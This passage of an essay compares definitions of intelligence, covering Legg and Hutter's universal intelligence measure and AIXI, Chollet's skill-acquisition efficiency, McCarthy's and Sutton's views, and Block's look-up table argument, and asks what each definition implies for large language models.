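# Intelligence as an Agent's Success or as the Programs a System Computes, and What Each Definition Says of Large Language Models

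## The question and the terms it needs

Intelligence is, roughly, whatever lets a person or an animal learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists have run modern tests for it since 1905, and computer scientists have tried to build intelligent machines since the 1950s, but neither field has settled on a definition. In 1986 the psychologists Sternberg and Detterman noted that two dozen prominent colleagues had each defined intelligence somewhat differently, as the AI researcher François Chollet recalls in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists about 70. Much of the disagreement among AI researchers is about whether to define intelligence by what a system achieves or by what goes on inside it while it does so.

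The main positions disagree about which of three things is intelligent. The first is a printed multiplication table with twelve rows and twelve columns, which contains 144 answers. The second is a page of instructions for long multiplication, an algorithm that multiplies by each digit in turn, shifts and adds. For 23 × 14, it produces 92 and 230, which add up to 322. A clerk who understands only single-digit arithmetic could follow the instructions, and so could a pocket calculator. The third is a pupil who has seen the answers to a few dozen multiplications and works out the method from them without a teacher.

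On the success view, intelligence is how well an agent does across a wide range of environments, regardless of its method. The table and the algorithm score equally wherever both give the right answer. The table scores lower than the algorithm on 23 × 14, and the pupil, who can also read a map and play draughts, scores far higher than both overall. Legg and Hutter (2007) turned this view into a mathematical measure in *Universal Intelligence*.

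The learning view equates intelligence with how efficiently a system gains new skills, which Chollet calls "skill-acquisition efficiency". Only the pupil gains new skills. The pupil's intelligence produced the algorithm, which will be no better at anything after a million multiplications.

Defenders of the program view say that intelligence lies in the programs or computations a system runs. On this view, the algorithm is a small piece of intelligence, whether it runs in a calculator or in the pupil's head. The table contains almost no intelligence, because using it takes no computation beyond finding the entry.

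The pupil does well on all three views, which is probably why we rarely have to choose between them when we talk about people. As Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing chess. A strong human player must therefore have learned the game, so other people can safely take the skill as a sign of a more general ability to learn. This inference fails for machines, because programmers can give a machine a skill that it never had to learn.

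### Agents, programs and the length of a program

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. Legg and Hutter illustrate the terms with a game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, so the reward is a dollar or nothing.

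With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each, so the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) is to guess 1 in every round. If the coins land heads nine times out of ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, and an agent that keeps count will sooner or later switch to guessing 2. The framework does not specify how the agent arrives at its guess. A slip of paper with "1" written on it scores as well as any statistician could in the fair game, and their scores differ only when the coins are biased. Multiplication can be described in the same way, with a pair of numbers as the observation, an answer as the action, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

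A program is a finite set of instructions that turns inputs into outputs, whatever material it runs in. The long-multiplication page is the same program whether a clerk follows it with a pencil or a chip carries it out. Most simple machines run only one program. A universal machine can run any program. Given a description of another machine and that machine's input, it behaves as the other machine would. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited.

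Programs also supply a way to measure how much pattern there is in something. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces the string on a fixed universal machine, the reference machine. In symbols,

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the reference machine, $\mathcal{U}(p) = x$ means that running the program $p$ on it produces the string $x$, and $l(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits (binary digits). A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, since a program of one line can print a zero a trillion times. An irregular string such as 111010110000010…, continued at random for a trillion digits, almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The reason is a matter of counting. There are far more long strings than short programs, and among all strings of a given length fewer than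 one in 500 has a program that is even ten bits shorter than the string.

Switching to a different reference machine changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This difference is negligible for very long strings but can be large for short ones. No program can compute $K$ for every string. Running programs from shortest to longest until one prints the string doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no general test can identify them.

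Complexity also lets us describe the table and the pupil more precisely. A multiplication table for all numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries and would fill several volumes. But as a string it is extremely regular, so a program of a few lines can print all of it. The pupil has worked out something like this short program from a few dozen of the entries.

### What a language model is

A large language model is a neural network, a program that passes lists of numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition. Training sets its weights, the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine what it computes. The network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge quantity of text, and after each batch of predictions an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. Developers then train the model further, typically with human judgments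 of its answers and with tasks whose answers a computer can check. In ordinary use the weights no longer change. The user supplies a prompt, and the model extends it one token at a time. If the prompt contains a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task, such as multiplications in an invented notation, the model will often solve the next one correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and since each new token depends on the text so far, a model can reject one method and try another. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a model that abandons its first approach to a mathematics problem halfway through.

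This makes a language model hard to compare with the three things on the desk. It has absorbed an enormous number of answers, which makes it like the table. Its weights stay fixed in use, like the instructions for long multiplication. Given a few examples in its prompt, it also does something that at least looks like what the pupil did.

### Two older pictures of the mind

The dispute is older than language models, and Chollet finds two conceptions of the mind behind it. In one, the mind is a collection of special-purpose skills, a large set of fairly static programs that together amount to intelligence. He associates this view mainly with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI and the author of *The Society of Mind* (1986), and links it to the evolutionary psychologists' idea that human cognition consists largely of adaptations to particular problems. In 1968 Minsky accordingly defined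 AI in terms of tasks, as the science of making machines do what would require intelligence if people did it. Researchers who held this view expected to achieve AI by writing human skills as rules and storing human knowledge in databases. Until the mid-1980s, many AI textbooks did not mention learning.

In the other conception, the mind is a general ability to learn, an idea symbolized by John Locke's blank slate. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed teaching a machine somewhat as one teaches a child, whose brain he compared to a new notebook with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". In 1958 Friedberg, another early researcher, wrote that people could either work out an exact science of translation, mathematics and management and program a machine with it, or build machines that can do such things without exact instructions. Interest in learning revived in the 1980s, and by the late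 2010s, according to Chollet, the blank slate had become the field's default assumption. He thinks both conceptions are probably wrong about humans.

The learning view clearly descends from the second picture. Minsky's picture can lead to either of the other two views. Chollet blames it for the habit of testing AI on one task after another, which measures success. But someone who believes that a mind is an assembly of programs could just as well conclude that we should examine the programs, which is the program view. The success view also fits partly with the second picture, because Legg and Hutter ask for success in a *wide range* of environments, and as Chollet notes, an agent that does not know in advance which tasks it will face has to be able to learn.

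### McCarthy's definition and Sutton's question

John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, combined success with computation in his definition. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." This definition concerns success in achieving goals, but the word "computational" excludes physical strength, money and good luck, which also help people achieve them.

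McCarthy took the computational half of his definition seriously. In a question-and-answer piece, he wrote that "Is this machine intelligent?" has no yes-or-no answer, because intelligence involves mechanisms, and computers have some of them and lack others. He judged that chess programs had reached grandmaster level with fewer intellectual mechanisms than a human player uses, by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". So two players could win equally often and still differ in intelligence. He also admitted that nobody could yet characterize in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. His definition does not characterize them either.

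Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards), adopted McCarthy's definition but thought it left open what a goal is and how anyone can tell whether a system has one. He uses the example of a thermostat in a short 2016 essay, which Andy Matuschak summarizes in his notes, *Rich Sutton*. Someone who lives in the house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism. Sutton borrows a solution from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that whether a system has a goal depends on the stance an observer takes towards it. In Sutton's version, which the reading notes *sutton2020john* take from a 2020 paper, a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

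This is a sensible account of how people use the word "goal", but usefulness depends on what the observer knows and wants. If engineers understood a machine's mechanism so well that talk of its goals no longer helped them, then, oddly, the machine would stop being a goal-achieving system for them, and so stop being intelligent, even though it had not changed.

Defining goals purely by behaviour raises a further difficulty. Bowling (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, considers what happens to McCarthy's definition if a goal is simply a specification of the desired policy. Computation then only executes the policy that already defines the goal, or rewrites it in another form. For example, if the goal is "answer 56 to 7 × 8, answer 63 to 7 × 9" and so on through every case, the goal already contains the multiplication table, and achieving it only requires copying. Bowling avoids this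 by treating goals as prior to the workings of any particular environment, so the agent still has to learn what behaviour will achieve them.

### One model, several verdicts

People's conclusions about actual systems depend on these distinctions. Four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a *Nature* commentary that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", as Daily Nous reports in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Sutton told Patel that language models have no goals, and that a system without goals is merely "a behaving system". When Patel suggested that predicting the next token is a goal, Sutton replied that it changes nothing in the world, because predicting tokens does not influence them. Patel then brought up the model that had won a gold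 medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that in mathematics such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that learning about the physical world is a different matter.

Sutton's denial is hard to reconcile with his own criterion. Someone who gives a model a mathematics problem will predict its output much better by supposing that it is trying to find the answer than by studying its billions of weights. Sutton might reply that "it writes what a person would write" predicts the output even better. The disagreement would then be about which description is most useful, and that may well vary by task.

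His objection in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* is about learning. He puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence and complains that their "weights never change" in use. His interviewer, Sonya Huang, answers that the models do some in-context learning. Whether that counts as learning makes a great difference on the learning view but little on the success view, where only results matter.

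Suppose a model multiplies five-digit numbers without error. On the success view, this counts a little toward its intelligence, and doing well at thousands of unrelated tasks too would count for much more. On the learning view, its intelligence depends on how many worked multiplications it needed in training and how much its designers built in. On the program view, it depends on whether the weights store many memorized products or carry out a procedure that works for any pair of numbers. The same model could rank high on one view and low on another, and its test score would not show which views rank it high.

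This dispute may be only about the meaning of a word. Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) compares six definitions using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a proposed definition of an inexact everyday concept is more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong. Carnap judged such definitions by their similarity to ordinary usage, their exactness, their fruitfulness for science and their simplicity. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, their concept of fish became less similar to ordinary usage but more fruitful. Carnap also found that "probability" was used for two separate concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" could also be used for separate concepts. If so, a researcher who calls a model intelligent because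 of its results and another who calls it unintelligent because of how it learned need not be contradicting each other, though they would still disagree about which property to build and test for.

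## Intelligence as success across many environments

Legg and Hutter built their measure from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence. They compared ten, including one by Alfred Binet, who designed the first modern intelligence test. All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, such as a problem or a new situation. Several mention some kind of success, which implies a goal, though the goal could be anything from good grades to skill at basketball. Some also mention learning and adaptation, which would be pointless for someone who knew exactly what was coming. Legg and Hutter condensed these ideas into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

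The sentence leaves out reasoning, planning and abstract thought, which 52 experts listed in a joint statement defining intelligence. Legg and Hutter agree that an agent without these capacities would achieve less. But they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities, so an agent that succeeded equally well by means unknown to humans would be just as intelligent.

### From the sentence to a formula

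The environment and the agent take turns, starting with the environment, producing a history $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots$ of observations, rewards and actions. The agent, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives each possible next action a probability based on the whole history so far. The environment, written $\mu$, is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. In the game with the two coins, the slip of paper with "1" on it is the agent that always guesses 1, whatever the history.

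The agent is given its goal through rewards. It always aims for as much reward as possible, and each environment determines what earns it. Dog training works in a similar way. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, but can use treats to teach it many different tricks, even though the dog only wants the treats.

Adding up the rewards takes some care. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second only 36, but the second draws level after 640 rounds and stays ahead from then on. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. The usual solution is to discount them, multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks from round to round. With a factor of 0.95 per round, an agent will hardly plan more than 20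 rounds ahead, and for any such horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter did not want an adjustable number in their definition, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. An agent's score in an environment is then simply its expected total reward,

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

where $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$ and $\mathbf{E}$ is the average over all the ways the interaction could go, each weighted by its probability. The coin game qualifies if a correct guess pays ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses 1 then scores ½, and one that always guesses 2 scores ¼.

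The definition covers every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including environments that involve chance. For example, a very short program can state that each side of a fair coin has a probability of one half, even though no program can predict the tosses. Without this restriction, most environments would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything, and no computer could run them as tests. Some critics object that the physical universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, and that even if such a law were discovered, a computable approximation would be accurate in a huge range of situations.

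Since there are infinitely many of these environments, they cannot all count equally. The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest of the hypotheses that fit the data. Intelligence tests already rely on it. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of $k$, and its next value is 58, but no examiner would give a mark for that. For agents that bet on simple patterns to do better on average, simple environments have to count more. So each environment has the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every additional bit halves the weight. Universal intelligence is the weighted sum

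$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\Upsilon$ (capital upsilon) is the intelligence of the agent $\pi$, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments with a total reward of at most 1. We multiply the agent's score in each environment by the environment's weight and add up the results. The reference machine uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. An agent's intelligence is therefore between 0 and 1.

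A complex environment can be easy to do well in. A very complex world might pay the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. The weights depend on how complex the environment is, not on how hard it is to do well there, because Occam's razor is about which description of the world to believe.

### Which agents score high

Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs are 3, 5 and 20 bits long. A learner scores 0.6 in each. A specialist scores a perfect 1.0 in the 20-bit environment and 0.1 in the other two.

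| Shortest program | Weight | Learner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 | 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.6 × 0.03125 = 0.01875 | 0.1 × 0.03125 = 0.003125 |
| 20 bits | 0.00000095 | 0.00000057 | 0.00000095 |
| Total | | about 0.094 | about 0.016 |

By this measure, the learner is six times as intelligent as the specialist. The 20-bit environment adds almost nothing to either total, because its weight is less than a millionth. To catch up, the specialist would have to score 1.0 to the learner's 0.6 in about 200,000 environments of that size.

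Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, below a very simple learning program. The program keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it picks up elementary regularities in almost any environment. Deep Blue would miss even trivial regularities outside chess, and the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe. If those rules changed, Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it, although Kasparov would still be a formidable player.

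Improvements to the simple learner raise its score. It fails in an environment that rewards only alternating between "up" and "down", because it ignores its own previous action. A version that looks two steps back succeeds. Both versions do badly on a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward in every round, and climbing brings none but leads to a ride down in the next round. Over two rounds, climbing and riding down brings more than five times as much reward as resting, so an agent that adds up the next two rewards it expects will climb.

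It is unclear how people would score on this scale. Much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

The formal definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent", and its inventors accept that even a gigantic look-up table, like the one the philosopher Ned Block imagined, would be highly intelligent if it scored well. The definition also does not penalize an agent for using a lot of computation. The inventors point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller.

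AIXI, an agent Hutter described in 2000, has the highest possible score, and the measure derives from it. For each computable environment $\mu$, AIXI starts with a degree of belief of $2^{-K(\mu)}$ that it is in that environment. After each observation and reward, it shifts its belief towards the environments that predicted the history best. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the environments. In the coin game, it would start with some belief in fair coins and some in each kind of bias, and a long run of double heads would lead it to guess 2. No computer can run AIXI because $K$ is uncomputable, and even if $K$ were computable, the planning would take impossibly long. AIXI still serves as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that both inventors of the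 measure helped write, treats Universal AI, the theory around AIXI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

AIXI has the highest total, but it is not the best agent in every environment. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, agents that start with a lot of knowledge about the Earth would do better here. Google's driving software, for example, would drive a car better than AIXI, but would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

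### Expected success and luck

Legg and Hutter use a game to distinguish intelligence from luck, which a definition based on success might seem to reward. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or no?" If the player answers "yes", the player gets the note, and if the answer is "no", the questioner keeps it. They repeat this with each note in turn. After trying both answers a few times, any sensible player will be saying "yes" by the thirteenth round, but in that round the questioner responds to "yes" by shooting the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. That player would have been lucky, and "yes" would still have been the intelligent choice given what the player knew.

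The formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that describing the gun takes ten more bits than describing the ordinary game, so the deadly version has 1/1,024 of the ordinary version's weight. Suppose also that all twenty notes together are worth a reward of 1. In the ordinary game, saying "no" in the thirteenth round loses the player one note, which reduces the reward by 0.05. In the deadly game, it saves the player's life, but because total rewards lie between 0 and 1, being shot lowers the reward by at most 1. After weighting, saying "no" therefore loses 0.05 and gains less than 0.001. Even this small gain disappears because there is an equally simple game in which saying "no" brings out the gun.

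### Dependence on the reference machine

The player who says "yes" scores higher only because the ordinary game counts for more than the deadly one. The same is true of agents in general. Critics of universal intelligence have cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which every method does equally well on average over all possible problems if each problem has the same weight. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem does not apply to their definition because its weights are unequal. They are right, but their definition then depends heavily on the justification for those weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which treats the definition as a conscientious attempt at the problem, rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as that justification.

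Even someone who accepts Occam's razor has to decide what counts as simple, and this depends on the reference machine. A new machine could read the first bit of a program and, if it is 1, run the specialist's 20-bit environment. If the bit is 0, it would treat the rest of the program exactly as the old machine does. The new machine is still universal, but the specialist's environment now has a one-bit program and a weight of ½, while the other two environments need 4 and 6 bits. The specialist now scores about 0.51 and the learner about 0.35, which reverses their ranking. The fixed number of bits that a change of machine can add or remove matters a great deal because most of the weight lies on short programs. The program for the specialist's environment became 19 bits shorter, which made the environment's weight more than 500,000 times as large.

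Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be if the choice of machine is unrestricted. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but drops the reward to 0 forever at the first deviation. Then they choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. An AIXI built on that machine will follow the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so. Even if the real environment has no such penalty, the agent never learns this, because what it observes while following the policy fits environments with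 and without the penalty equally well.

Leike and Hutter call such a set of starting weights a dogmatic prior. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time and do worse than an agent that guesses at random. An AIXI built on one machine and scored on another can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score, while any computable policy, including "do nothing", can get arbitrarily close to the highest. They conclude that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective".

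This is hard to dispute as a statement about the numbers, but it does less to undermine comparisons like the one between Deep Blue and the simple learner, because reversing them would take a machine with chess practically built in. Legg and Hutter found that the order of their simple agents did not depend much on which natural machine they chose, but nobody has defined "natural". In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looked for a neutral weighting by imagining universal computers that emulate one another at random and measuring how often each comes up in the long run. Unnatural computers should be hard to emulate and so should come up rarely. Müller proved that no stable frequencies exist, and gave reasons to think that every other attempt to find a neutral weighting must fail too. We could instead require that short programs translate between our machine and some standard one,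 but as Leike and Hutter note, we would then have the same problem in choosing the standard.

Part of the trouble is that AIXI explores too little to discard a bad starting assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends more exploration, for instance by Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current credibility, and acts on it for a while. This improves the agent but not the measure, because "do nothing" would still score near the top on a rigged machine.

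### A measure that nobody can compute

$\Upsilon$ is uncomputable because $K$ is. Legg and Hutter reply that $\Upsilon$ is a definition and not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check for every kind, so in practice people run many statistical tests. If we defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good defence of uncomputable definitions, provided we can approximate them.

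A tester could generate programs at random, run the agent in the environments they describe, and weight each score by the length of the program. Legg and Joel Veness developed a computable approximation of the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). One obstacle to any such test is that a program found by the tester gives only an upper limit on an environment's complexity, since a shorter one may exist. A common way round this is to replace $K$ with a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced in 1973,

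$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) : \mathcal{U}(p) = x \,\}$$

where $\tau(p)$ is the number of steps that the program $p$ takes. A program that runs for about a million steps pays 20 extra bits. This makes the measure computable, because a search can abandon any program once its running time has cost more bits than it could possibly save. It also agrees with intuition, since few people would call a pattern simple if the short program behind it had to run for centuries.

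In 2007, the C-test of 1998 was the only usable test based on a formal definition of intelligence that Legg and Hutter knew of. Test takers fill in missing letters in a series, and $Kt$ is used to rate the difficulty. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves two patterns and continues with g, has a complexity of 12. The test excludes a series such as a, b, b, c, c, because "the *n*th letter *n* times" predicts another c, while "one a, then each later letter twice" predicts a d, and the two rules are about equally long. Requiring one rule to be clearly the shortest also makes the results less sensitive to the reference machine.

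Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, updates the test by using a language model as the reference machine. A program is then a prompt in ordinary language, and it counts as longer in bits when the model assigns its words a lower probability. The series "William I, William II, Henry I" becomes simple because the model can produce it from "the kings and queens of England", a short and fairly probable phrase. On the minimal computer of the original test, a program would more or less have to spell out the names. Twelve language models took the new test, and their success fell as the estimated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

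This gives testers a definite machine and a complexity they can estimate, but it gives up the scale Legg and Hutter wanted, one that favoured no culture or species, because whatever is simple for a language model is simple against a background of human culture. That loss presumably matters less to Chollet, who rejects the idea of a universal scale. Legg and Hutter's main complaint about the original C-test was that the agent never has to act ("Succeeding in the real world requires you to be more than an insightful spectator!"), and the questions here are still sequences to continue.

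### Competence or intelligence

Even if the measure could be computed perfectly, it might not measure intelligence. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the ability to achieve goals in many environments is better called competence. Most agents could achieve far fewer goals if they lost their legs, but they would be no less intelligent. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* makes the same objection using the example of money, since a billion dollars would help almost anyone achieve almost anything.

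The objection works better against the one-sentence definition than against the formula. $\Upsilon$ depends only on $\pi$, a rule for turning histories into actions. An agent that controls a body sends it commands, and the body is part of the environment. A world in which the command "step forward" moves the body and a world in which it does nothing are two different environments, and the sum already includes both. Someone who loses their legs has moved from the first to the second, which worsens their prospects but changes neither $\pi$ nor $\Upsilon$. A commenter on the second essay gives the same answer about the billion dollars, arguing that the money is part of the state of the world and that the only thing an agent brings to every environment is its reasoning.

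The LessWrong essay also proposes separating intelligence from processing speed and storage capacity. The formula does separate it from speed. The environment waits for each action, so a fast computer and a slow one that run the same program are the same agent. The formula does not separate intelligence from storage, because an agent that forgets its previous action follows a different rule from one that remembers it and will usually score lower, as the simple learner did when it needed to alternate.

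Rewards raise a similar question about where the agent ends. Legg and Hutter place them in the environment, although the pain of touching something hot arises inside a person. They concede that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which would interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly. But they cannot allow an agent to fully control its own rewards, because the perfect agent would then give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not require rewards and extends AIXI to agents with other utility functions, which rate how good a history is for the agent.

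So the agent in this theory is much less than a person, and for people the boundary between agent and environment is hard to draw. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* raises the cases of charisma and physical strength, which, like intelligence, come from a person's body. The commenter replies that an algorithm can be charismatic, if it has social skills or learns them easily, but cannot be physically strong, and admits that the line gets fuzzier once the agent is part of the world it acts on. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks the whole division is a mistake, because what software does depends on the hardware that interprets it, so claims about how well a disembodied program would perform cannot be objective. Bennett proposes treating cognition as part of the environment instead. A stroke can take away a person's control over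 their legs, their ability to plan, or both. The first loss looks like a change in the environment and the second like a change in the agent, but the formula does not specify where in the nervous system the boundary lies.

Even if we could draw the line, the success view would make it true by definition that intelligence helps people get what they want. We usually think of this as a fact about the world that could have been otherwise. Imagine a society in which people cooperate only with partners who can prove that they are a little slow, so that slow people prosper. If environments like this one were given most of the weight, the slow agents would be the intelligent ones on the success view. Anyone who finds that absurd must think of intelligence as something other than success, perhaps as the planning and abstraction that usually lead to it.

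## Whether it matters how success is produced: the look-up table

Legg and Hutter were willing to call a gigantic look-up table intelligent. Ned Block had devised the table, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), to refute the idea that what a system does, or would do, settles whether it is intelligent. By "intelligent" he meant roughly that something thinks or reasons at all, not that it does so better than something else. His disagreement with Legg and Hutter is therefore partly about what the word means, but also about whether a system's inner workings matter, which they deny.

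Block first strengthened his opponents' position. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The result depends on how gullible the judge is. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code, answering remarks about a father with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore dropped the judge. In his version, conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks nobody makes. Because this is a capacity, a paralysed person still has it, and so does a clever person who plays dumb. Block also granted, for the sake of argument, that someone could define "sensible" without relying on intelligence.

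He argues against this definition by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length. The machine would have the full capacity, but it would only look up entries, and nothing that only looks up entries is intelligent. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

### The machine

English has a finite number of words, so a typist could type only a finite number of sequences of sentences in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, a large, well-funded team goes through them all, keeps those that read as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. To make the replies convincing, the team might write what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

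When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge then types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up. A smaller version stores a tree, with one reply to each possible opening remark, a branch for each remark that could follow, one reply to each of those, and so on. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

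The example extends beyond typed conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent for that reason, yet only a finite number of such series can occur in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a response to each one, and a robot with the list would act as sensibly as a person in every situation. The example therefore applies to universal intelligence, where an agent is just a rule that turns histories into actions. A table can contain any such rule for histories up to any fixed length.

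### Whether such a machine is possible

The obvious objection is that the table is too big. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and arbitrarily assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree needs only one reply to each remark, but if the judge makes 50 remarks, it would still have about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

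Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. If being a champion meant owning a gold medal, an imaginary thief with a stolen medal would be a champion, and that would be enough to reject the definition even if no such thief existed. Block adds that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a human head.

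This is a good answer to someone who *defines* intelligence by behaviour, but not to someone who only uses behaviour as evidence. If a real system can talk sensibly for an hour about anything we choose, we can be sure that it is not running Block's table. We can be less sure when the task is narrower. A table of the products of all 8.1 billion ordered pairs of five-digit numbers would take up about 35 gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

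Another objection is that the table runs out after an hour, so a test of unspecified length would expose it. Block points out that people have a limit too, since no human could pass a test that lasted 500 years. The critic may reply that our language mechanisms would carry on if we had unlimited memory and no distractions. Block agrees, because this reply appeals to how the behavior is produced, which is what he thinks matters.

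### Whether the machine is unintelligent

Most readers probably share Block's verdict, but it is harder to say what justifies it. One suggestion is that the intelligence belongs to whoever filled in the table. Block describes a man, Jones, who seems brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. But Block thinks that if engineers give a machine general methods of learning and problem solving, its solutions are its own, just as a child's ideas do not belong to the parents.

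Block concedes in a footnote that the suggestion can't be the whole explanation. He would consider the same machine just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, without any programmers, because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". His whole argument therefore rests on the judgement that looking things up is too simple to be thinking.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply subtitled "Why Block's argument against behaviorism is unsound", agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. Defending this view requires finding a flaw in the machine's conversation, but there should be none within the hour if the programmers did their job.

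One can also accept Block's machine as a thought experiment but reject his verdict that it isn't intelligent. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, imagines a book that gives the best response to any situation, from a breakup to an unproved conjecture. He says the book is "obviously" intelligent, because a reader who followed it could do anything physically possible. Vastola thinks intelligence is a matter of degree and even bacteria have some, so he can concede this more easily than Block could. The two have opposite intuitions about nearly the same case, and I don't think either could persuade the other.

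### The case for judging from outside

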